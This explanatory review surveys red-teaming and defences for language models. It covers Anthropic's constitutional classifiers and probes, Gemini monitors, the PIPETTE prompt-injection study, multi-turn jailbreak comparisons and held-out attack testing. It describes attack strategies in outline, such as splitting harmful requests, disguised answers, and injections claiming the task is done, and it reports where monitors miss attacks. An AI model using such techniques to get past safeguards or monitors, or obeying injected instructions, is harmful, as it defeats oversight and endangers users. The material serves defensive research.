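Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are trained on data generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted topics. Language models write example conversations for each topic, and software translates, rephrases and disguises them to produce more training data. One filter checks the user's input, and a second scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

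Sharma and colleagues added automated red-teaming to this process. An attacker model receives descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, outlines a whole conversation and then fills in each stage. Attacks that a judge model classifies as successful go into a pool of examples for later attempts and can also become training data for the filters.

Training on every successful attack made the filters refuse too much. Many of the attacks had produced answers that the judge considered harmful but that often had little to do with the original question. A conversation meant to extract a recipe for a nerve agent might end in a general explanation of solvents. Training the filter to treat that conversation as an attack teaches it to block general chemistry explanations.

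To fix this, Sharma and colleagues used a stricter test of whether an attack had succeeded. They asked each original question to a model that had not been trained to refuse, and kept an attack only if the answer it produced contained enough of the same information as that model's answer. They also added roughly as many harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, the attacks and harmless questions made up less than 2% of the training data.

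This seems to conflict with *Rapid Response*, where more generated attacks helped even though some were faulty, but the two filters were built for different tasks. The *Rapid Response* filter had to recognise six kinds of disguise, and Peng and colleagues measured its false alarms on everyday queries. Anthropic's filter had to separate dangerous chemistry from ordinary chemistry, and mislabelled examples near that boundary do more damage.

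### From a prototype to a usable filter

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype trained partly on these automated attacks by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. None of them got it to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. One report seemed to succeed, but the cause was a programming error that let some text through after the filter had flagged it. Red-teaming found that error, but retraining would not have fixed it.

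The prototype was too strict for real use because it refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai. For a second system, which covered only chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues wrote a longer list of harmless topics, used more training data and reset the thresholds. They left out the automated red-teaming data because the harmless questions that came with it were too similar to the restricted topics and made the training data noisier.

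The second system lowered the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to under 5%, in a test that included techniques the filters had not been trained on. It refused about 19 more of 5,000 sampled Claude.ai conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It also raised the estimated cost of serving the model by 23.7%. This estimate uses Anthropic's prices per token and includes running the filters, but not training or attacking them.

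The attacks behind these figures didn't adapt to the finished system, and Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds partly by how many attacks in their jailbreak dataset the filters caught, which may make the filters look more effective than they are. Refusal rates for some users are also far from the average, and a chemist would notice the filters much more often than most people. The filters blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

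The large fall in jailbreak success can't be attributed to automated red-teaming, because the system with the published figures wasn't trained on the attacks that method generated. Sharma and colleagues did find that these attacks improved the prototype. They also describe a loop that reduced false alarms in early experiments. They looked for harmless topics that a filter wrongly blocked, added them to the constitution and retrained the filter.

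### New attacks and a redesigned filter

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that people later used to get past the previous generation of filters. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material. In the other, the model answers in a disguised form that sometimes makes sense only to someone who has seen the question. The attacks had a drawback for the attacker, because the model performed worse while following such instructions. Its accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another.

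Cunningham and colleagues changed the filter's design rather than collecting examples, generating variants and retraining, as *Rapid Response* would suggest. The old output filter examined answers without the questions, and more examples could not have supplied that context. The new "exchange classifier" judges each answer together with its question. It was more robust but cost about 50% more to run than the earlier pair of filters.

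To save computation, they next added a lightweight first filter that passes suspicious conversations to a more accurate one. The first filter doesn't refuse anything itself, so a high rate of false alarms is acceptable.

In the final design, a linear probe does this first check. While a model writes, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up:

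z = w · a + b

where a is the list of numbers for one token, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and a higher z means more likely harm. In training, Cunningham and colleagues average z over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm.

Each training label applies to a whole conversation, but a harmful conversation may begin innocently. The training therefore weights each position in proportion to exp(z), with z averaged as above. An innocent opening has a low z and gets little weight, so the probe is barely penalised for scoring it as harmless. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation has a high z and is penalised heavily.

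The probe uses numbers the main model has already calculated, so it adds almost no computation. In one example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate language model needs about eight billion. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned classifier, and the system combines their scores.

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack all four systems. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack got a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

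| System | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Computation, compared with the earlier generation | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but that rate is based on a single discovery. If it were as vulnerable as the earlier generation, 198,000 attempts would reveal an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence for judging answers in context is stronger. All three newer systems do this, and together they had eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts. The comparison is imperfect because the systems protected different Claude models and the questions and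 rewards changed between rounds.

The reduction in computation is clearer. The best-known figure is that the final system uses about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but that classifier used an unusually large amount. The final system uses about 29 times less than the earlier generation. Some of the reduction came from newer models and more efficient software.

The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%. But they measured the earlier generation's refusal rate on production traffic at 0.073%, and compared with that, the new system cut refusals by about a third. The new system also refused slightly more than the exchange classifier and the two-stage filter.

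Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak, defined here as an attack that got the system to answer all eight questions at half detail or better. Such results may not last, since the earlier generation of filters turned out to have four universal jailbreaks by the same standard, which took an average of 27 hours to find. Participants in the bounty programme found none in the two-stage filter, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

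Anthropic's filters improved through repeated attack and repair, but people carried out the attacks in these tests, and much of the improvement came from a change in design. Cunningham and colleagues list using automated red-teaming to improve the training data as future work.

### Cheap monitors for Gemini

Google DeepMind has also put probes into production. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes check users' messages but not the model's answers. The best probes made about as many errors overall as a Gemini model prompted to do the same monitoring, and cost less than one ten-thousandth as much.

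Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a slightly lower error rate than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty in both error rates is large. The probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Flash.

The overall error is a weighted average that reflects Google's priorities. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms could disrupt millions of users. The separate error rates are more informative about jailbreaks. The "selected probe" below is the one Kramár and colleagues used in further experiments, and the "sensitive probe" is a variant that flags traffic more readily.

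| Monitor | Known jailbreaks missed | Automated red-teaming attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary coding requests | False alarms on harmless security questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 2.4% | 42.5% | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| Sensitive probe | 0.8% | 3.9% | 1.9% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.3% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6% | 33.9% | 0.2% | 6.7% |

The selected probe beat both Gemini models on known jailbreaks but missed more of the automated attacks than either model did. A developer that tested only public jailbreaks would have picked the probe and overlooked its main weakness. The sensitive probe missed few attacks of either kind, but it flagged 44% of very long harmless prompts, so Google couldn't have used it on real traffic.

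Kramár and colleagues kept both kinds of jailbreak out of the probes' training data. They didn't retrain a probe on the attacks it had missed, the step that would have completed the red-teaming loop. Retraining should take few resources, since the probes learned from only 3,175 examples. It's unclear whether it would help against the next set of attacks, and Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

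In their automated red-teaming, Kramár and colleagues first had an attacker model revise each attempt after learning whether the last one had worked. This was not significantly better than asking Gemini 2.5 Pro once to work the harmful request into a story, so they adopted the simpler method. At OpenAI, by contrast, Wallace and colleagues found that feedback helped attackers a good deal with direct prompt injections. Revision may have helped little against Gemini's monitors because single attempts already succeeded so often. Kramár and colleagues had also used an automated search to improve the instructions for writing these attacks, so some of the trial and error may have taken place beforehand.

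That search needed supervision. In early runs, it sometimes produced prompts long enough to crash the server, because the scoring counted a missing response as a successful attack. Kramár and colleagues then counted missing responses as failures. In a loop that retrained a filter automatically, the same scoring error would have filled the training data with overlong prompts instead of jailbreaks.

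If one well-made attempt works about as well as a series of revisions, attackers leave fewer failed attempts for a developer to notice. Rapid response would then depend more on recognising the harmful answer itself.

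## Why finding more attacks may not make a model harder to attack

*PIPETTE*, a November 2026 study of indirect prompt injection by He and colleagues, found in one comparison that the agent trained against the more successful attacker was easier to attack than the agent trained against the less successful one. The study was testing the assumption that developers should prefer the attacker with the highest success rate. Because a red-teaming loop trains on successful attacks, that attacker fills the training set faster and seems to leave fewer weaknesses for anyone else to find.

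### A contest between two red-teamers

The study compared two published attackers: RL-Hammer, from *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), and the attacker from *PISmith* (2026). Both are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write injections. Each trained for 250 steps against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 560 practice tasks. A task pairs a user's legitimate request with something the attacker wants the agent to do instead. The target models stayed fixed during the search, and He and colleagues kept every injection that worked.

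They then retrained the original models on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the agent learns to copy the actions it took when the same data contained no injection. In reinforcement learning, it chooses its own actions and earns a reward only if it completes the user's task without carrying out the injected one.

The test used 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a separate benchmark, and three attacks that were not used to build either collection. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates chat formatting. TAP and Genetic are adaptive searches that try up to 250 and 248 injections per task, respectively. The worst-case ASR is the share of the 40 tasks on which the most successful of the three attacks worked.

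PISmith was clearly the better attacker on Qwen3-4B. It broke 68.75% of the practice tasks at least once and collected 7,132 injections. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282, although its default settings gave it twice as many attempts (32,000 versus 16,000). But after reinforcement learning, the agent trained on PISmith's injections had a worst-case ASR of 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's.

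The table shows all four settings. Before retraining, benign utility was 61.86% for Qwen3-4B and 40.21% for Llama.

| Model | Training method | Worst-case ASR, RL-Hammer data | Worst-case ASR, PISmith data | Benign utility, RL-Hammer data | Benign utility, PISmith data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 54.64% | 60.82% |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 49.48% | 53.61% |
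| Llama 3.1 8B | Reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 29.90% | 25.77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 15.46% | 16.49% |

PISmith's data produced the more vulnerable agent in three settings. The exception was supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B, where it did slightly better.

### How much the contest shows

The largest gap is between 19 and 11 successful attacks, each out of 40. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, rightly calls this a small test. The difference is 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 11, so chance could plausibly explain it. The other three gaps are one or two tasks each. The standard error also leaves out chance variation in training, which might turn out differently if repeated.

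The two Llama settings hardly test the assumption because the two attackers performed similarly there. PISmith broke 27.32% of the practice tasks and collected 1,783 injections, while RL-Hammer broke 25.18% and collected 1,671. Attackers this similar should produce similar defenders, and they did. One attacker found far more injections than the other only on Qwen3-4B, where the two training methods gave opposite results.

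The study shows that an attacker can break twice as many tasks and supply two-thirds more training examples without clearly benefiting the defender, though it doesn't establish that the extra attacks do harm. Success rate alone is therefore not enough to judge a red-teamer.

A reduced ability to complete tasks may explain part of the largest gap. Qwen3-4B completed 53 of 97 ordinary tasks after reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's data, compared with 59 after training on PISmith's. An agent that has become worse at ordinary tasks may also be worse at carrying out injected ones.

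The 40 test tasks were also unusually vulnerable. He and colleagues picked them because fixed attacks had already worked on them against the original Qwen3-4B. An adaptive search needs around 250 agent runs per task, so running both searches on all 420 tasks could have taken over 200,000 runs for each defence. The selection makes the absolute rates a poor guide to ordinary use, but it doesn't obviously favour either red-teamer, since all the agents faced the same tasks.

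The study by He and colleagues ran only one round of attack and retraining, which is its main limitation as evidence about continuous red-teaming. Alternating the two over several rounds might correct some of the repetition that weakens a single batch of attacks, which is why Yun and colleagues retrained their victim model during the search. He and colleagues leave repeated rounds to future work. They acknowledge that one round can't reveal weaknesses that appear only after retraining, but suspect that a new attacker would succeed too rarely against their hardened agent to learn much.

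### Why attackers repeat themselves

He and colleagues attribute the gap partly to mode collapse, the repeated use of a few strategies. Both attackers write a group of candidate injections for a task. A candidate gets a reward r of 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and the training compares this with the rest of the group:

A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes candidates with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If four of 16 candidates work, each success has an A of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

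A strategy that the attacker has already used a thousand times gets the same 1.7 as a new one. If the attacker learns to claim that the user's task is already finished, it can repeat that claim on task after task. This raises its success rate and enlarges the training set without exposing the agent to anything new.

Both attackers have features meant to limit repetition. RL-Hammer has optional rewards for varied text, based on how many word sequences the injections share or on the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. According to He and colleagues, Wen and colleagues reported that the attacker earned these rewards by changing capital letters and wording or by adding irrelevant text. PISmith has a bonus for unpredictable word choice, but the bonus shrinks once attacks succeed often enough, which is when the attacker has a successful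 attack to repeat.

These measures compare whole texts, so names, email addresses and account numbers can count for more than the attack's strategy. Two injections that request payments to different people might share almost no words, yet use the same strategy of claiming that the user's task is finished. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), a self-play system for safety training, penalises prompts that resemble earlier successes in wording or embedding, so it may have the same weakness. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had already supplemented its diversity scores for prompt injections with sample attacks because diversity is hard to measure. OpenAI instead relied on training GPT-Red against many defenders.

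### Measuring strategies instead of wording

PIPETTE sorts injections by how they redirect the agent. It builds a strategy dictionary, using a method that Dabas and colleagues developed for jailbreaks in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*:

1. A language model reads each successful injection and describes every strategy in it, leaving out details of the task.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers, x.
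3. Software looks for 32 basic strategies, each also a list of numbers, that can be combined to approximate all the descriptions.
4. A language model gives each basic strategy a name and a definition, and near-duplicates are merged.

For a given description, the software chooses the weights γ that minimise

½‖x − Dγ‖² + λ‖γ‖₁

where D contains the basic strategies. The first term penalises a poor match, and the second penalises large weights, which keeps most of them at or near zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. An injection can therefore count as a mixture of two or three known strategies instead of having to fit a single category.

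The Explainability Score measures how much of a new injection the dictionary already covers. A grader model rates from 1 to 5 how fully the five closest strategies explain the injection. The software converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means the injection uses a familiar strategy, and a score near 0 means the dictionary doesn't adequately explain it.

An injection can get a low score even when the dictionary covers much of it. The grader gives critical parts of an injection a weight of 2 and other parts a weight of 1. Suppose an injection has two critical parts and one minor part, and the dictionary covers the minor part and one critical part. Coverage is three-fifths, which earns a rating of 2. The grader then subtracts a point for the missing critical part, and the final score is 0.

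He et al. built a new dictionary after every 25 steps of each search and tested how well it explained ChatInject's attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the first two dictionaries, even though its collection kept growing.

The fall is odd, because adding attacks to a collection can't remove strategies from it. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies came to dominate the calculation. A dictionary with only 32 places may then leave out rare strategies, so the score would reflect how often strategies occur as well as which ones are in the collection. Frequency could still matter for training, since an agent may learn little from a strategy it rarely encounters. But He and colleagues haven't checked the grader against human labels, and they say they haven't shown that low coverage was the only cause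 of the weaker defence.

### Rewarding the attacker for new strategies

PIPETTE's own attacker earns the usual reward for success and a second reward for coverage:

coverage reward = success × (1 − Explainability Score)

A successful injection with a score of 0.9 earns a reward of 0.1, and one with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8. A failed injection earns nothing, so the attacker isn't rewarded for attempts that are new but don't work. The software rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps and keeps the earlier strategies, so the attacker can't earn the reward again by returning to an old one.

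This attacker broke 70.54% of the practice tasks on Qwen3-4B and 41.07% on Llama, more than either rival. Its dictionaries also explained ChatInject's attacks better, with scores of about 0.60 and 0.77. He and colleagues then trained the models on its injections with the same two methods, which gave the lowest worst-case ASR in all four settings. The rates on Qwen3-4B were 20.0% after reinforcement learning and 2.5% after supervised fine-tuning, and those on Llama were 10.0% and 5.0%.

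The coverage reward may explain only part of the results, because PIPETTE's attacker also had the largest collection, with 8,299 injections on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama. But size alone seems unlikely to explain them, because the Qwen collection was only 16% larger than PISmith's, while worst-case ASR after reinforcement learning was less than half as high.

A difference in sampling is harder to dismiss as the reason for PIPETTE's more varied attacks. Its attacker worked on 12 tasks at each step, while the methods it was compared with worked on four. Over 250 steps, that gave it 3,000 turns at a task instead of 1,000, with fewer candidates per turn. More exposure to different tasks could have produced more varied attacks even without the coverage reward. Running the same attacker without that reward would help separate the two explanations.

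### Keeping the agent useful

Supervised fine-tuning on PIPETTE's attacks gave low attack success rates but reduced Llama's benign utility from 40.21% to 29.90%. PIPETTE therefore includes its own retraining method, in which the agent learns to check, before it acts, whether the text it has just received contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request.

The method also gives feedback on individual word fragments. During training, the developer knows where the injection is and can add a hidden instruction to ignore it or one to obey it. A fragment earns credit if it is more likely under the instruction to ignore the injection than under the instruction to obey it. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the whole attempt one score, which doesn't show whether an agent failed because it obeyed the injection or because it stopped too early.

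With this method, benign utility was 64.95% on Qwen3-4B and 41.24% on Llama. Out of 97 tasks, that is three more than the original Qwen3-4B completed and one more than the original Llama, so the agents appear to have lost no measurable usefulness.

He and colleagues tested the full system with the two adaptive searches on Llama and two larger models. Attack success is the share of the same 40 tasks on which a search succeeded within its limit of about 250 attempts.

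| Model | Defence | TAP | Genetic | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 41.24% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None added | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.81% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.54% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.78% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None added | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.52% |
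| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.48% |

Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD are earlier defences that also retrain the model. Fixed attacks succeed about as rarely against them as against PIPETTE. On Llama, for example, their average success rate was 0.81% against Meta-SecAlign and 0.43% against PIPETTE. Under the Genetic search, Meta-SecAlign failed on five of the 40 tasks and PIPETTE on one. The systems differ in training data and methods, so the comparison can't show how much of PIPETTE's advantage comes from varied attacks.

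During the Genetic search attack on Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent completed from 97.5% to 90.0%.

A stronger attacker might also do better. The searches used a four-billion-parameter model to write injections. Its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE, so it could learn about the defence only by watching the agent respond. An attacker who knew about PIPETTE's second check could try to make the injected action look like a necessary part of the user's request.

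### The cost of finding something new

A developer with a fixed budget needs to know what the next hour of red-teaming will add. If most new successful prompts repeat old strategies, the number of new strategies found per dollar or per hour of computation is a better measure of progress than the number of successful prompts.

*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) shows that an attacker can succeed more often while using fewer techniques. Its attacker for indirect prompt injection works from a list of 34 techniques, divided into 132 variants. The paper compares two strategies against Qwen3.6-35B, each allowed up to 529 attempts per task. Repeatedly revising one strong attack succeeded on 67.0% of tasks and used 20 techniques. Trying every variant on the list and then revising the failures succeeded on 42.9% of tasks and used 31 techniques.

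The first search found all 20 of its techniques within its first 100 attempts. Its attack success rate (ASR) kept rising after that, so a developer who watched only ASR would have seen steady progress and kept paying for the search.

The second search also became less productive. Its first pass through the list took about 29 GPU-hours and found 26 techniques, or roughly 1.1 GPU-hours each. Revising the failures took another 67 GPU-hours and found five more, or about 13 each. Between the two stages, the GPU-hours needed for each additional broken task roughly tripled, while those needed for each new technique rose twelvefold.

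*ASPIRE* (2026), another red-teaming system for agents, also counts both successes and distinct vulnerabilities. Damianakis and Psounis cite its comparison of a search that only refined known attacks with one that only explored. The refining search had a higher ASR, 45.5% against 40.0%, but found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while the exploring search found 81.

Counting strategies also has problems. AutoPI uses the same list to write attacks and to measure their variety, which gives it an advantage. When Damianakis and Psounis compared equal numbers of successes, its lead over the best rival shrank to 22.9 techniques versus 20.4. Sorting attacks also takes computation, which should count toward the defender's budget. AutoPI's labels required three calls to Claude Opus 5.5 for each of 2,485 texts, and PIPETTE runs a 14-billion-parameter grader during its search. A count also treats all strategies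 as equal, although blocking one that works on half of all tasks may be more useful than blocking five that rarely work.

Finding more strategies per dollar also hasn't been shown to produce a more robust model. Damianakis and Psounis didn't train a defender on their attacks. They cite a more direct result from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), in which He, Wang and colleagues added generated attacks to the training data. These attacks clustered around two templates, and ASR on an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. This supports the explanation in *PIPETTE*, but the same four researchers wrote both papers, so it isn't independent confirmation.

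A direct test would be to train copies of one model on collections with the same number of injections but different numbers of strategies. To answer the question about cost, experimenters would also need to compare collections that cost the same to produce and sort. Both comparisons should use many test tasks that were not chosen for their vulnerability.

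## Tests against attack methods absent from training

A developer can keep an attack out of the training data and still test the model on something very similar. Suppose a model has learned to refuse a request for poison that a user presents as a scene in a novel. If a tester invents a different novel, the wording is new. Asking for malware instead changes the goal, and putting the scene in a web page that an agent reads changes the setting. Disguising the request as something other than fiction changes the strategy. The tester could also use a method published after the developer trained the model. In the hardest test, someone who knows how the defence works keeps revising the attack in response to the model's refusals.

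Researchers describe all of these attacks as "unseen" or "held-out", but resisting each kind shows something different. Resisting new wording shows that the model recognises a trick and not just its exact text. Peng and colleagues mostly tested this, using altered versions of attacks that their filter already covered. Resisting new goals and settings, as GPT-5.6 did in some of OpenAI's held-out environments, shows that the recognition isn't tied to one subject or task. A model that resists a new strategy, such as the ones PIPETTE's agents faced, may be responding to what the user wants and not only to how they ask for it. If an attack was published after the defence was built, the developer can't have tuned the defence to it, even by accident. Only tests with an adaptive attacker show how well a defence works once someone changes their attacks in response to it.

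These levels are only a rough ranking. A recently published method may be an old technique under a new name, and an adaptive attacker may succeed with a familiar one.

### An old jailbreak that still worked

The easiest test is to reuse a public attack unchanged. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports such a test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In May 2026, FAR.AI sent the model a jailbreak written for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media, along with harmful requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The jailbreak succeeded on 100% of the requests and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other jailbreaks, which took roughly 45 and 150 minutes, each succeeded on 99.6%.

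The model refused all of the same harmful requests when they were undisguised, so testing only plain requests would have produced an ASR of zero. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

DeepSeek could have found this unpatched attack by replaying public jailbreaks before the release, without an automated attacker. Struppek and colleagues can't tell from their test whether DeepSeek runs a red-teaming loop or changed its safeguards between the two models, but any changes didn't stop this attack. A loop whose attacker learns only from its own successes could miss a jailbreak that anyone can find on social media.

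Such a miss is more serious when a model's weights are open. DeepSeek can add a filter to its own service, but it can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. For those copies, continuous red-teaming has to finish before release, and anything found later can only help the next model.

Other companies' models do much better against mostly public attack techniques, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* shows for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

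### From one message to a conversation

Moving from a single message to a conversation changes an attack more than rewording it does. In May 2026, Cisco compared the two formats on 15 closed models from five companies. It sent each model 2,006 single messages and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total across the 15, in which the attacker could adapt after each turn. The tests included both jailbreaks and direct prompt injections. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), calculated per attack, for seven of the models.

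| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Which model looks safest depends on whether the attack is a single message or a conversation. Single-message attacks succeeded far less often against Gemini 3 Pro than against Nova Micro, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against Gemini as against Nova Micro. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of the 15 models, even though about a third of single-message attacks worked on it. For eight of the models, the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points.

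Cisco also sorted the conversations into five attack strategies, such as role-play and gradual escalation. Each strategy's average success rate across all the models was between 20% and 30%, but within each strategy the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart. No strategy worked well or badly against every model, so a developer can't assume that one company's results will predict another's.

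The comparison is a limited test of format. The harmful requests were apparently not matched between the two sets, so some of the difference may come from what the attackers asked for. Cisco deliberately included many prompts that tend to work, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. It also counted success per attack, and conversations averaged almost five attacks, so an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in a conversation could be higher than the rates in the table.

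The study also doesn't isolate continuous red-teaming. Cisco tested finished models and doesn't know which attacks each company used in training, so some models may have been trained against multi-turn attacks and others not. A 40-point difference between two models might also come from a setting. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast halved its multi-turn ASR, a larger change than most of the training experiments described so far produced against multi-turn attacks.

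Cisco tested the models without the filters that companies normally put around them. Amy Chang, who leads this research at Cisco, says in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that such guardrails reduce the risk but don't remove it. In an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, also described in the article, multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn attacks.

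Continuous red-teaming with an attacker that writes only single messages, as in the self-play system of Liu and colleagues, can therefore leave a model almost as vulnerable to multi-turn attacks as it was before.

### Attacks published after training

A tester who holds out an attack strategy from training has to decide which strategies count as different. Splitting attacks by publication date avoids some of that judgement. The tester trains the defence on attacks published before a cutoff and tests it on later ones, which resembles the position of a developer who has just released a model.

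Most collections of jailbreaks don't include the date each one appeared. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) provides a dated dataset for testing detectors, the filters that try to recognise jailbreaks. It combines archived snapshots of a website that listed current jailbreaks, relabelled examples from another collection, and dated harmless conversations from WildChat. Researchers can use it to test a detector on attacks later than those it was trained on, and to study how to keep retraining it as new attacks appear.

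Attacks that date from after the training cutoff don't necessarily use new methods, however. *JailbreaksOverTime* describes how one person discovers a jailbreak and shares it, and many others then use it. Much of the hostile traffic after the cutoff may therefore consist of copies of earlier jailbreaks. A detector could catch nearly all of this traffic and still miss every new method, so the tester also needs separate results for methods that first appeared after the cutoff.

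In *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025), Dabas and colleagues test the hypothesis that most later jailbreaks recombine techniques from earlier attacks. They reduced the techniques in 32 jailbreak papers, published over two years, to the kind of dictionary that PIPETTE later adapted for prompt injections. They then checked how well a dictionary built from earlier attacks explained later ones. A few earlier techniques were usually enough to explain a new attack, and the explanations improved as the dictionary covered more techniques.

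If the hypothesis is right, a developer doesn't have to predict the next jailbreak in full. Dabas and colleagues therefore train models on many combinations of known techniques instead of on separate published attacks. They report that this substantially improved resistance to unseen attacks, including multi-turn ones, while keeping over-refusal low. They also found that the range of techniques mattered, not just the amount of data. This fits PIPETTE's finding that a larger collection of injections didn't reliably produce a stronger defence.

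Explaining an attack afterwards is much easier than stopping it. If the techniques in a dictionary of attack techniques are broad enough, such as "gives a false reason for the request", they will explain almost any jailbreak. Even if the techniques are precise, a dictionary of 32, the size used in PIPETTE, contains 4,960 different sets of three. A model could recognise each technique separately and still be fooled by a set it had not seen in training.

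### Four attacks that were partly familiar

*Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (Pu, Li and colleagues, August 2025) presents a jailbreak defence based on a similar idea. The Beijing team reviewed thirteen jailbreak techniques and listed 21 "meta-operations", which are basic ways to hide what a request is for, such as replacing words or translating the request.

They trained the defended model in two stages. It first learned from worked examples to look at the whole prompt, pick out suspicious parts, name the operations used and infer the hidden request. Reinforcement learning followed. The model earned one point for a correct answer and one for consistent reasoning, and these scores were then compared with those of other answers to the same prompt. It could also earn a bonus for naming an operation that was not on the list:

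bonus = min(α × H, |r| / κ)

Here H measures the model's uncertainty about the words that name the operation, r is its ordinary reward after the comparison, α is a constant and κ is a constant greater than 1. The bonus encourages the model to consider disguises it wasn't trained on. The cap keeps each bonus smaller than the ordinary reward, so the model can't earn a high reward just by inventing one strange operation.

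Pu and colleagues tested the defence on three open models against four attacks they call unseen, and ASR stayed below 10% in every case. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. SafeDecoding is an earlier defence that changes how a model selects words. The last column lists the operations on the training list that are most similar to each attack.

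| Attack | No defence | SafeDecoding | Meta-operations defence | Similar operations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunctionAttack | 88.29% | 11.23% | 2.45% | Nested scenarios, mapping |
| FlipAttack | 94.35% | 10.45% | 6.32% | Reversal of text |
| SeqAR | 93.22% | 8.39% | 4.06% | Fictional scenarios |
| QueryAttack | 91.12% | 9.22% | 3.87% | Code and other formats |

The last column suggests that the list covers at least some of these four attacks, although Pu and colleagues say it doesn't. FlipAttack reverses text, and "reversal" is on the list. QueryAttack puts a request into a structured query language, and the list includes code framing and alternative formats. Pu and colleagues also note that two of the trained operations resemble part of FunctionAttack. They date all four attacks to 2025, but their reference for FlipAttack is an October 2024 preprint.

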